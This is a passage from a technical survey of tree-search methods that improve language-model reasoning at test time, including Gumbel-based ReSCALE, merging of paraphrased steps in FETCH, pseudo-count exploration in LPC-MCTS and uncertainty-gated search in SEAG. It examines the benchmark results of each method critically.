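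Suppose instead that A and B are equally probable, and that the network scores everything under B at 0.7 and everything under A at 0.6, except for one finished answer of $96 that it scores at 0.9. After 20 simulations, B leads by 12 visits to 8 and the search picks it. If the search then finds the $96 answer, and every later visit to A ends there, A has 35 visits after 50 simulations and B has 15, so the longer search picks the wrong step. Choosing by average would not help, because A's average has risen to 0.83 while B's is still 0.7. A bigger tree also contains more text for the network to overrate. Ugadiarov and colleagues report the imbalance without tracing it to particular scores, so this is only a possible explanation.

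### Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving

ReSCALE takes its selection rules from Gumbel AlphaZero. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues introduced that algorithm in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) because AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy when it leaves some steps at the root unvisited.

Gumbel sampling decides which steps the search considers at the root. Each candidate gets the score g + ln p, where p is the model's probability for the step and g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The program can compute g as −ln(−ln u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the candidate with the highest score is equivalent to drawing one step according to the model's probabilities, and taking the top M is equivalent to drawing M steps without replacement. The search usually selects probable steps, but a step with a probability of 0.1 still outranks one with 0.6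 one time in seven.

Sequential Halving (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) then divides the simulations among these candidates. It splits the budget into equal rounds, shares each round's simulations evenly among the remaining candidates, and then drops the worse half. Ugadiarov and colleagues illustrate it with 24 simulations and 8 candidates, which gives three rounds of 8 simulations.

| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Left afterwards |
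|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The two finalists end with seven visits each, so the visit counts cannot decide between them. The ranking after each round uses

g + ln p + (50 + n_max)·v

where v is the step's average value and n_max is the visit count of the most visited step. The large multiplier makes the values dominate. After the first round, a lead of only 0.035 in value makes up for a probability of 0.1 against 0.6.

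In the first jacket example, ten simulations would give each step five visits, with averages of 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B. B would then win about two times in three, and the Gumbel noise would make A win the rest. In the second example, 25 visits each give averages of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, so Sequential Halving also picks the wrong step. It prevents early scores from distorting the distribution of visits, but it doesn't correct for an answer that the network consistently overrates.

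Danihelka and colleagues chose Sequential Halving to minimize simple regret, which measures only how much worse the final choice is than the best option. In that respect, Sequential Halving suits a search better than the bandit rule behind UCT.

Below the root, ReSCALE uses the same mixture of probability and value to set a target share of visits for each step, then visits the step furthest below its target. The multiplier also has a strong effect here. If two equally probable steps differ by 0.1 in value, the better one's target is more than 99% of visits. The search below the root is therefore close to greedy, and the protection against early commitment applies mainly at the root. However, each step of the final answer is chosen at the root.

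### What the improvement depends on

With ReSCALE, average accuracy rose at each budget level, to 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24. Ugadiarov and colleagues also removed its two main parts in turn, using GSM8K, 50 simulations, a width of up to 24 and a depth of up to 16. The full method scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, to about the baseline's level. Removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points, a less certain effect given a spread of 0.9 points over three runs. Sequential Halving changes both how the search distributes visits and how it makes the final choice, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

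The decline in the baseline is harder to interpret. The researchers raised the width, depth and number of simulations together from the small budget to the large one, then grouped the runs by the tokens they used, so the results do not establish that extra simulations alone lower accuracy. Width alone can affect accuracy a great deal. When Feng and colleagues widened the same kind of search on Game24 from 6 to 20 to 50 steps per node, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 63.3% to 74.5%.

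The figures in the table are also averages over different combinations of settings. On Game24 with a small budget, the baseline's results had a standard deviation of 12 points, far larger than any difference between the two methods. The best single Game24 result, 86.7%, came from the baseline at that small budget. ReSCALE's best result on GSM8K within the three budget groups, 60.2%, came at the medium budget rather than the large one. For someone who can tune the settings on similar questions, ReSCALE's advantage is smaller than the difference in averages, and on Game24 it may disappear.

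At the small budget, the baseline was slightly ahead on both tasks, though by less than the spread. This is odd, because Danihelka and colleagues found that the Gumbel version helped most in games with few simulations.

Sequential Halving follows a fixed schedule. The program sets the number of rounds, the simulations per round and the fraction of candidates to drop before scoring any of them. Scores determine which candidates survive, but the search does not stop early if one candidate is far ahead after the first round, or add simulations if the final round is close. If ReSCALE's gain is real, it comes from a better fixed rule and is not evidence that a search must adapt its settings to feedback.

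### Lookahead pathology

Ugadiarov and colleagues compare the baseline's decline to lookahead pathology, in which searching further leads to worse decisions. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s in artificial two-player games. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed that it can also occur in UCT. They generated games with an adjustable "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a winning position into a losing one. For each setting, they ran UCT on 500 games with 10 to 100,000 simulations.

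When the critical rate was 1, so that every such move lost, longer searches found the right first move less often, regardless of the exploration constant or the number of moves per position. The effect almost disappeared at a rate of 0.5.

Nguyen and Ramanujan's explanation is nearly the reverse of the one for ReSCALE. If UCT explores too much, it builds an evenly spread tree. Deep in that tree, wins are about as common after a bad first move as after a good one, so averaging hides the difference between the moves. This can happen even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. Results get worse with more search in both cases, but probably for different reasons, and spreading visits more evenly could worsen the problem Nguyen and Ramanujan describe.

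Another possible cause, which Wei and colleagues mention in their 2025 survey, is that a larger search can make the reward model score text unlike its training data.

Other MCTS-based searches improve as the budget grows. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested one called DPTS with a fixed width of 4 and a maximum depth of 16. Raising its budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem increased Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 23.4% to 45.5%. The gain came from finishing more problems, as the search produced a complete answer for only 29% of them with the smaller budget and 71% with the larger one. Among the problems with at least one complete answer, the share solved fell from about 80% to 64%, presumably because the additional ones were harder.

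### Tree search and best-of-N at equal cost

Best-of-32 was a weak baseline for ReSCALE. At about 110 tokens per answer, the large GSM8K budget would allow around 155 answers. There are also better ways to use the samples. With the same base model, Feng and colleagues reached 55.9% on GSM8K from ten answers by adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct final answer and choosing the one with the highest total. When they gave sampling and their AlphaZero-style search similar numbers of tokens, sampling scored 52.3% on GSM8K and the search 51.9%. On Game24, the search scored 63.3% and sampling 50.6%, though the search used fewer tokens.

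Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared the methods more broadly, using a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the process reward model trained for it. Averaged over 23 mathematics datasets, best-of-8 scored 72.7% and MCTS 71.2%, although MCTS generated about 11 times as many tokens. The difference was not statistically significant, and MCTS's lower average is due entirely to one dataset, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that dataset, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, which is still a small gain for 11 times the tokens. The gap on MMLU-STEM is so large that it may reflect a technical fault rather than the quality of the search.

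At least one of the eight sampled answers was right for 79.8% of the questions, so the reward model often failed to select a correct answer when one was available. Its scores were also less informative earlier in a solution, where a tree search has to use them. On GSM8K, best-of-8 scored 96.4%, which leaves hardly any room for a gain like the one ReSCALE made with Llama2-7B.

Verifier-guided beam search can beat independent sampling at small budgets but lose to it at large ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares independent sampling with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step and permanently discards the rest. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one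 solution, fell behind at 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, it trailed by nearly 30 points. In a related set of runs, 77% to 89% of the failures occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

This measure favors sampling, because it rewards variety and never requires the program to pick an answer. However, comparing the methods at an equal number of finished solutions favors beam search, because that count leaves out the tokens spent on discarded steps. The result does not apply directly to MCTS, which can return to a neglected branch.

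Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) compared the methods at equal numbers of generated tokens in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. Each method returned the finished answer that the reward model scored highest, so their repeated sampling is a form of best-of-N. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of Math500.

| Model | Tokens | Best-of-N | Plain MCTS | BG-MCTS |
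|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 | 45.0% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 63.2% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20,000 | 66.4% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 70.2% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10,000 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20,000 | 76.1% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
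| Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Plain MCTS improved with every increase in budget, but it beat best-of-N only with the largest model and at least 20,000 tokens.

BG-MCTS, the paper's own method, multiplies the exploration bonus by the fraction of the token budget that remains, so it explores widely at first and then increasingly follows the best branches. As tokens run out, it also favors deeper unfinished solutions and becomes less likely to open new branches. It beat best-of-N in seven of the nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The shrinking bonus does not account for all of this advantage. When added by itself to plain MCTS, it raised Llama's accuracy at 10,000 and 20,000 tokens but lowered it slightly at 30,000.

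These margins are small for a level with 134 problems, even averaged over three runs. The token count also leaves out the reward model's computation, and the reward model scores every step in a tree search but only the finished answers in best-of-N.

Miyamoto and colleagues found a much larger advantage on 120 university physics questions, where plain MCTS with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 23.7% and repeated sampling averaged 14.7%. MCTS scored each unfinished solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer, which is not available outside a benchmark.

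## Paraphrased steps treated as new: FETCH and LPC-MCTS

In the searches described so far, a reworded step gets its own branch and its own exploration bonus, and no exploration constant can correct this. FETCH (2025) addresses this by merging branches that mean the same thing. LPC-MCTS (2026) keeps the branches separate but replaces their visit counts with a learned estimate of how familiar each step is.

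### Duplicates and noisy scores

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, began with a pilot study of how tree search uses tokens. They ran best-first search, which always extends the unexplored node with the highest verifier score, on GSM8K with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Generating 10 next steps per node instead of 5 used far more tokens and raised accuracy by only about 0.5%. The search also used about as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, where extra search should be more useful.

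Part of the explanation was that the model proposed duplicate steps, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", and the search extended both. Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 nodes at random, generated 2, 3, 5 or 10 next steps from each, and grouped the steps by meaning. The number of steps per group rose steadily with the number generated, so many of the extra steps were duplicates. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found redundancy with a newer model, where most continuations from the same point had a similarity above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical.

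Suppose a node has four branches, and three of them are paraphrases of the same wrong step. Three of the first four visits test the same idea. Each paraphrase also grows its own subtree, where the model can duplicate later steps. If every step is worded three ways, there are 81 copies of the same four-step argument.

The other problem was that the verifier gave inconsistent scores to solutions that reached the right answer. When Wang and colleagues sampled 10 such solutions to each problem, the scores varied widely, most of all on hard problems.

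Noise of this kind can leave good solutions unfinished. Suppose two half-written solutions are equally promising and both score 0.70. The search extends the first, and the new step scores 0.62 because of an awkward phrase, so the search switches to the second. The second solution's next step scores 0.60, so the search switches back. Each solution advances slowly, and the budget may run out before either is complete.

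Noisy scores are more harmful when there are many candidates. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model a verifier's score as the true value of a partial solution plus a bounded bias and random noise. The more dead ends among the candidates, the more likely one is to get a lucky score and outrank every candidate that could still succeed. Suppose a good step has a true value of 0.7, dead ends have a value of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single dead end outranks the good step about 8% of the time. With nine dead ends, at least one does so about 33% of the time.

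Nine paraphrases of one wrong step would be as harmful as nine different wrong steps if the verifier's errors in scoring them were independent. But a verifier probably makes similar errors on similar text, which would reduce the effect. The theory also concerns beam search, not MCTS.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues also suggest that verifier errors do the most harm on hard problems. With 32 solutions per problem and a verifier trained to predict whether a partial solution will succeed, beam search trailed independent sampling by 3 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest.

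### Merging steps and steadying the verifier

FETCH merges duplicates each time the search expands a node. An embedding model turns the text of each new node into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. A clustering algorithm starts with every node in its own group and keeps joining the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a set threshold. The number of branches therefore depends on how many different steps the language model proposes, so ten rewordings of one step become a single branch. The threshold is fixed, but Wang and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar results.

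Each group becomes one node, with the highest verifier score among its members. In tests with best-first search, this worked better than using the average or the lowest score. A group can still score high by luck, though, so merging doesn't remove the effect that Joo and Klabjan describe. FETCH also keeps the individual members and extends a group from each in turn, starting with the highest-scoring one, so the search can still use a step merged by mistake.

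Ordinary embedding models are unreliable for detecting mathematical equivalence. One of them, SimCSE, often misses differences between numbers, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 100,000 pairs of steps per dataset. They labeled pairs either by asking a language model whether the two steps were equivalent or by taking a continuation written after one step and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to it after each. If the probabilities were nearly the same, they counted the steps as equivalent.

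Both kinds of label worked about equally well. With the second kind, the correlation between the embedding model's similarity scores and human judgments rose from 0.46 to 0.88 on GSM8K and from 0.41 to 0.66 on MATH.

Wang and colleagues changed the verifier's training to make it less noisy. The usual method labels a step by whether solutions containing it reach the correct answer. For GSM8K they sampled only 16 solutions per training problem, each generated from the beginning, so a typical intermediate step appeared in one or a few of them. An error in the last line could give a correct early step a label of 0.

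Temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), softens such labels by mixing the final result G with the verifier's own scores for the m steps in between, v₁ to vₘ:

target = (1 − λ)·(v₁ + λ·v₂ + … + λᵐ⁻¹·vₘ) + λᵐ·G

Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.8. With three steps in between, the final result has a weight of 0.51 and the three scores have weights of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. If those steps scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 but the solution failed, the target for the early step would be 0.35 instead of 0. The drawback is that the verifier learns partly from its own estimates, including its mistakes.

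During the search, FETCH also averages the scores of two verifiers. If their errors are independent and equally large, this lowers the standard deviation of the error by about 29%. On MATH, Wang and colleagues used only the averaging, because the training labels there already came from many completions of each step.

### Savings from merging, accuracy from better scores

Wang and colleagues tested both remedies on four search algorithms. The table shows the MCTS results and the average number of tokens generated per problem. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems.

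| Version | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 83.8%, 10,700 tokens | 67.6%, 14,100 tokens | 37.4%, 59,000 tokens |
| + merging | 84.5%, 3,030 tokens | 67.0%, 3,430 tokens | 38.0%, 20,300 tokens |
| + steadier scores | 85.4%, 8,840 tokens | 68.6%, 14,400 tokens | 39.4%, 66,600 tokens |
| + both (FETCH) | 85.3%, 2,600 tokens | 68.8%, 3,530 tokens | 40.0%, 22,900 tokens |

Merging accounts for nearly all of the savings. It cut token use by 66% to 76% and changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, so the duplicates mostly wasted computation without causing wrong answers. Steadier scores account for most of the gain in accuracy. That gain is modest, at 1.5 points on GSM8K (about 20 of 1,319 problems) and 2.6 points on MATH (13 of 500).

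Much of the computation that FETCH saves is specific to MCTS. On GSM8K, best-first search with the same two remedies scored 85.2% using 870 tokens, a third as many as MCTS with FETCH. Best-of-10 with the original verifier scored 81.9% using 830 tokens. On MATH, plain MCTS used about 24 times as many tokens as a verifier-weighted vote over ten sampled answers, but solved only one more problem. The token counts leave out the computation for the embedding model and the second verifier.

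### Similar wording and equivalent reasoning

A program that merges steps by wording would merge "divide $80 by 0.8" with "multiply $80 by 0.8", even though the first gives $100 and the second gives $64. It would keep "add 20% to $80" separate from "multiply $80 by 1.2", even though both give $96.

In *EquivPruner*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much such mistakes matter. Their program also removes equivalent steps from MCTS, using a detector trained on 80,000 pairs of steps that GPT-4o had labeled. They count two steps as equivalent only if both use the same method, so different routes to the same number remain separate. The table compares this detector with a general sentence-similarity model, using Mistral-7B on MATH.

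| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 36.6% | 49,251 |
| + general similarity model | 33.0% | 30,876 |
| + trained equivalence detector | 37.4% | 38,265 |

The general model saved more tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, presumably because it removed steps that only looked redundant. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the drop was only 0.8 points. On GSM8K, the trained detector cut token use by 38% to 48% with three different models, and accuracy changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points. This separately supports the finding that duplicates account for a large share of the compute MCTS uses.

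*Chopping Trees* (2025) describes another system, SSDP, which merges similar steps using an encoder, without extra training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, SSDP took less than half as long per problem as the search it was built on, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.5%. On MATH500 the same model lost only 0.4 points. The paper lists as limitations that similar text can differ in logic and that the similarity threshold is set by hand.

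Even with the untrained embedding model, merging did not lower FETCH's accuracy in best-first search, which was 82.7% with merging and 82.4% without. This may be because FETCH keeps the extra steps in each group in reserve, whereas EquivPruner and SSDP delete all but one.

Merging also can't supply an idea that the model never proposed. If all the suggestions at a node are versions of the same mistake, removing the copies leaves one wrong branch. Li and Tao (2026) report in *LiTS* that when the number of possible steps is unlimited, the main obstacle to effective tree search is a lack of variety in the model's proposals, not the quality of the rewards. The results for FETCH suggest the opposite, since better scores improved accuracy more than merging did. But FETCH removes repetition only after the model has produced it, so the experiments don't show how much a more varied set of proposals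 would have helped.

### Five counters for one idea

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, keep every branch and change only the count in UCT's exploration bonus. They call the problem count fragmentation, because different wordings of the same line of reasoning split its visits among separate counters.

In one search tree, branches A and B use the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, while branch C takes another approach. A has had 8 visits, and B and C have had 1 each. With c = 1, UCT gives A an exploration bonus of 0.54 and gives B and C 1.52 each, as if B were as unexplored as C. If A and B shared a count of 9, each would have a bonus of 0.51, and C would still have 1.52.

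To calculate the cost of separate counters, Zhang and colleagues return to the slot machines of the bandit problem and sort the machines into groups with identical payoffs. Suppose a group of m inferior machines pays Δ less than the best machine on average. UCB1 keeps trying an inferior machine until its bonus, √(2·ln T / n), is smaller than Δ. Over T rounds, this takes about 2·ln T / Δ² plays, and each play loses Δ. With separate counters, the gambler pays this price for every machine in the group. With a shared counter, the gambler pays it once for the whole group. Theorem 1 states that in the long run

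regret with separate counts ≈ 2·ln T × the sum of m/Δ over the inferior groups

regret with shared counts ≈ 2·ln T × the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior groups

For five equivalent wrong actions, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the leading term is about 184 with separate counts and 37 with a shared one. These values correspond to about 368 and 74 wrong choices. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for trees, where the excess from separate counts adds up along the path to the best answer.

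The searches in their experiments are much shorter, with at most 24 simulations per problem in training and 128 in evaluation. The formula, like the limit for UCB1, is of no use at that size, since it gives 194 wrong choices in 128 rounds. Sharing could still help in a small tree, but we can't tell from the theorem how much.

The theorem also assumes that the program can identify equivalent actions and that the best action has no paraphrases. If the model phrases the right step five ways and a wrong step only one way, separate counters give the right step five bonuses. Sharing the count removes this accidental advantage.

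### Counting with coin flips

LPC-MCTS doesn't have the groups, so it estimates how often steps like the current one have come up. It does this with a Coin Flip Network. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) introduced the network for programs that explore video games and simulated robot tasks, where situations rarely repeat exactly.

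Every time the program reaches a situation, it flips several coins and records +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Each coin's average is +1 or −1 after one visit and approaches zero over many visits, because heads and tails tend to cancel. The expected square of the average after n visits is 1/n, so the program can estimate the number of visits from the flips. This example uses three visits and four coins.

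| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Visit 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Visit 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |

The squares average one third, which gives a count of 3. The match is exact only because of the flips chosen for this example. Other flips would give a somewhat different estimate, and using more coins reduces the error.

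Counting this way becomes useful when a network learns to predict the flips from a description of the situation. It can't predict a random flip, so it learns to output the average of the flips in its training data. If two situations have similar descriptions, the network tends to average over the flips for both, and its output shrinks as though they shared a counter. This gives a pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar a situation is without requiring an exact repetition.

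Zhang and colleagues attach a small network with 20 outputs to the language model's internal representation of each token. For each step, they keep the 30% of tokens that seem least familiar, discard isolated ones, and average the rest to get the step's pseudo-count. The pseudo-count replaces the visit count n(a) in UCT, and the sum of all the branches' pseudo-counts replaces N. Q remains an ordinary average, and the exploration constant stays fixed at 2.

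Lobel and colleagues found that the prediction for a situation unlike anything in the training data tends to be near zero, which makes the situation look familiar. They correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network. Zhang and colleagues define their network as a single linear layer without this addition, although its random starting weights may have a similar effect.

### How much the branches share

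In the examples Zhang and colleagues present, the pseudo-counts work as intended. In one geometry problem, two branches that continue the same algebra have counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a third that uses a different theorem has a count of 8.5.

The pattern is weaker in a larger sample. For pairs of steps from the same problem, the correlation between similarity in pseudo-count and similarity in meaning was 0.25 to 0.36. Separate embedding models measured the similarity in meaning. The step with the closest pseudo-count was the closest in meaning 24% to 29% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. A low correlation is partly expected, because two unrelated steps can be equally familiar.

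In a more direct test, the counter was trained 16 times on one branch. The pseudo-counts of siblings that followed the same reasoning then rose by 5.5% on average, and those of siblings that took another approach fell by 3.2%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the effect is far smaller than the full sharing that Theorem 1 assumes. Under full sharing, 16 visits to one branch would raise the count of a sibling with the same reasoning from 10 to 26, whereas a 5.5% rise takes it to 10.55.

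Zhang and colleagues also freeze the counter at inference, so visits in the current search don't affect the pseudo-counts. During training, they update it every four simulations and carry it over from one problem to the next, so it reflects everything the model has explored so far.

The bonuses at a node therefore stay the same unless the node gains a new branch. If the three branches in the geometry example were the only ones, their bonuses would be 1.09, 1.06 and 1.29. The third bonus would stay about 0.2 higher than the others however often the search visited that branch, and the search would switch to another branch only when the average values changed.

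Any benefit at inference must therefore come from a learned preference for steps that were unusual during training, rather than from the sharing of visit counts within the current tree that the theorem analyzes.

### Results on competition mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems using a code interpreter. They first fine-tuned the models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on solutions found by tree search. The table gives average scores on five sets of competition problems from 2024 to 2026.

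| Training after fine-tuning | Method at inference | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Independent samples | 10.00% | 30.46% |
| None | MCTS | 12.42% | 27.38% |
| With MCTS | Independent samples | 22.33% | 53.29% |
| With MCTS | MCTS | 27.83% | 62.13% |
| With LPC-MCTS | Independent samples | 24.25% | 54.00% |
| With LPC-MCTS | MCTS | 29.00% | 63.79% |
| With LPC-MCTS | LPC-MCTS | 32.79% | 66.50% |

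The last two rows use the same trained model and differ only in the count used at inference. Replacing visit counts with pseudo-counts raised the average by 3.79 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. Using LPC-MCTS instead of standard MCTS in both training and inference raised it by 4.96 and 4.37 points, respectively.

The scores are consistent with 30 problems per set, or 150 in all. A gain of 3.79 points would then equal going from all wrong to all right on fewer than six problems. The results also varied between sets, and on the 2026 AIME, a US competition, pseudo-counts at inference lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 1.46 points.

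Each score is the share of 16 solutions that were correct, counting any the search had not found after 128 simulations as wrong. A method can therefore score higher by completing more solutions or by finding more copies of a right answer it already had. The score doesn't measure how often the search would have chosen the right final answer.

The search had no reference answers at inference, so it gave a reward of +1 to solutions that agreed with the most common answer so far and −1 to the rest. This reward guides the search toward the majority answer, whether or not it is correct. It also complicates the comparison with independent samples, which were scored individually without a majority vote.

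Before reinforcement learning, plain MCTS lowered the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score from 30.46% to 27.38%, although it raised the score of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B. Wrong majority answers or unfinished solutions could explain the drop, but the averages alone are not enough to tell which. After reinforcement learning with MCTS, the same kind of search added almost 9 points to Qwen3-4B's score.

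LPC-MCTS also changes which solutions the model learns from. In mathematics training, it collects up to 12 solutions per problem and keeps the 8 most unusual, meaning those with the lowest average pseudo-counts. When Zhang and colleagues kept this selection but used ordinary visit counts in every search, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.63% and Qwen3-4B 62.17%. The selection therefore produced 2.80 of the 4.96 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained over standard MCTS, but almost none of Qwen3-4B's gain.

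The 30.63% is also higher than the 29.00% that Qwen2.5-7B reached with ordinary counts at inference after full LPC-MCTS training. Using pseudo-counts in the training search therefore seems to have made this model slightly worse under a standard search, while it improved Qwen3-4B. Differences of one or two points between training runs may be due to chance.

The method adds little overhead. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, LPC-MCTS generated 22% fewer tokens than MCTS with Qwen3-4B and 42% fewer with Qwen2.5-7B. The time per solution hardly changed, and the counter took up 5% to 7% of the search time. Training took up to 20% longer.

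### Smaller gains on questions with retrieval

Zhang and colleagues also tested LPC-MCTS on seven sets of factual questions, letting the model search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These tests are closer to hallucination than competition mathematics is, and the gains were smaller.

| Training | Search at inference | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | MCTS | 44.57% | 43.47% |
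| LPC-MCTS | MCTS | 46.25% | 44.73% |
| LPC-MCTS | LPC-MCTS | 46.83% | 45.18% |

Changing only the count at inference added 0.58 and 0.45 points. Training with LPC-MCTS had a larger effect, adding 1.68 and 1.26 points when both models used standard MCTS at inference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to narrower trees. In a sample of 256 trees per task, the question-answering searches averaged 1.82 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics. With so few branches, a better rule for choosing between them can make little difference. The explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in their models, the depth of their trees and the number of solutions collected. A direct test would vary the number of branches within one task.

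## Thresholds on model uncertainty: SEAG and UAA

A search with a fixed budget uses as much computation on a question the model answers reliably as on a hard one. SEAG (2025) and UAA (2026) use a threshold on the model's uncertainty to avoid this. SEAG decides once per question whether to search, and UAA decides at each step how many branches to grow. Both treat similarity among the model's samples as certainty, so both search least when the samples agree, even if the samples all repeat the same mistake.

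### A vote before the search

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, begin by sampling ten answers to the question, as in self-consistency. If q(y) is the share of samples that give the answer y, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ q(y)·ln q(y)

The entropy H is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. If H is at most a threshold τ, SEAG returns the most common answer without building a tree; otherwise, it starts a tree search.

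Suppose that ten attempts at the jacket question split 9 to 1, and then that they split 5 to 5:

H(9 to 1) = −(0.9·ln 0.9 + 0.1·ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

H(5 to 5) = −(0.5·ln 0.5 + 0.5·ln 0.5) = 0.693

With τ = 0.5, SEAG answers directly in the first case and searches in the second. The formula uses only the shares, so the decision is the same whether the nine matching answers are $100 or $96.

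Entropy can also be higher when the majority is larger. If seven answers agree and the other three are all different, H is 0.94, higher than for the 5-to-5 tie. With τ = 0.8, SEAG would answer the tied question without a search but run a search on the one with a clear majority.

### Grouping sub-questions and stopping early

SEAG's search follows RAP's method of breaking a question into sub-questions, with four candidates per node and at most ten simulations. Like FETCH, it merges paraphrases, but it groups two sub-questions when DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, judges that each implies the other. On GSM8K, the four candidates formed 2.3 groups on average at the first step and 1.8 at the fourth.

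PUCT then chooses between groups. A group's prior is the sum of its members' probabilities, so an idea that the model words in three ways gets the combined probability of all three. The theory behind LPC-MCTS discounts such repetition, whereas Lee and colleagues treat it as evidence for the idea. Their approach helps when the model's most common suggestion is right, but makes premature convergence more likely when it is wrong.

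They also tried to get more variety by asking the model for a sub-question that differed in meaning from earlier ones, but this reduced variety. The average number of groups at the first step on GSM8K fell from 2.31 to 1.37, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.2%.

The search can end before its tenth simulation. For each finished path, the program multiplies each step's reward by the size of that step's group and adds up the results. It then sums these totals over all paths with the same answer, and stops once the highest sum reaches a threshold α. For example, a path with three steps, each with a reward of 0.8, and groups of 3, 2 and 4 has a total of 7.2. A second path with the same total and answer brings the sum to 14.4, above the threshold of 11 that Lee and colleagues used. The program doesn't check how close the other answers are, so an answer with 11.1 ends the search even if another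 has 10.9. Longer paths also reach the threshold sooner, because every step adds to the total.

### Accuracy and model calls

Lee and colleagues tested SEAG on 400 questions from GSM8K and 400 from ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The table shows accuracy and the average number of model calls per question.

| Benchmark and model | Vote over 10 answers | RAP | SEAG without the gate | SEAG |
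|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 84.5%, 10 | 82.5%, 128 | 85.0%, 83 | 86.0%, 42 |
| GSM8K, Llama-2-13B | 41.7%, 10 | 37.2%, 122 | 40.3%, 69 | 43.5%, 53 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 66.5%, 10 | 66.7%, 162 | 67.5%, 99 | 68.5%, 84 |
| ARC, Llama-3-8B | 82.3%, 10 | 81.2%, 197 | 83.0%, 96 | 84.8%, 46 |
| ARC, Llama-2-13B | 63.7%, 10 | 63.7%, 247 | 63.2%, 146 | 63.8%, 27 |
| ARC, Mistral-7B | 70.8%, 10 | 70.5%, 313 | 71.3%, 155 | 72.5%, 111 |

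On average, SEAG scored 2.9 percentage points higher than RAP with 31% as many calls, but RAP is a weak baseline because it beat the simple vote in only one of the six comparisons. SEAG beat the vote by an average of 1.6 points, or about six questions out of 400, and each result comes from a single run.

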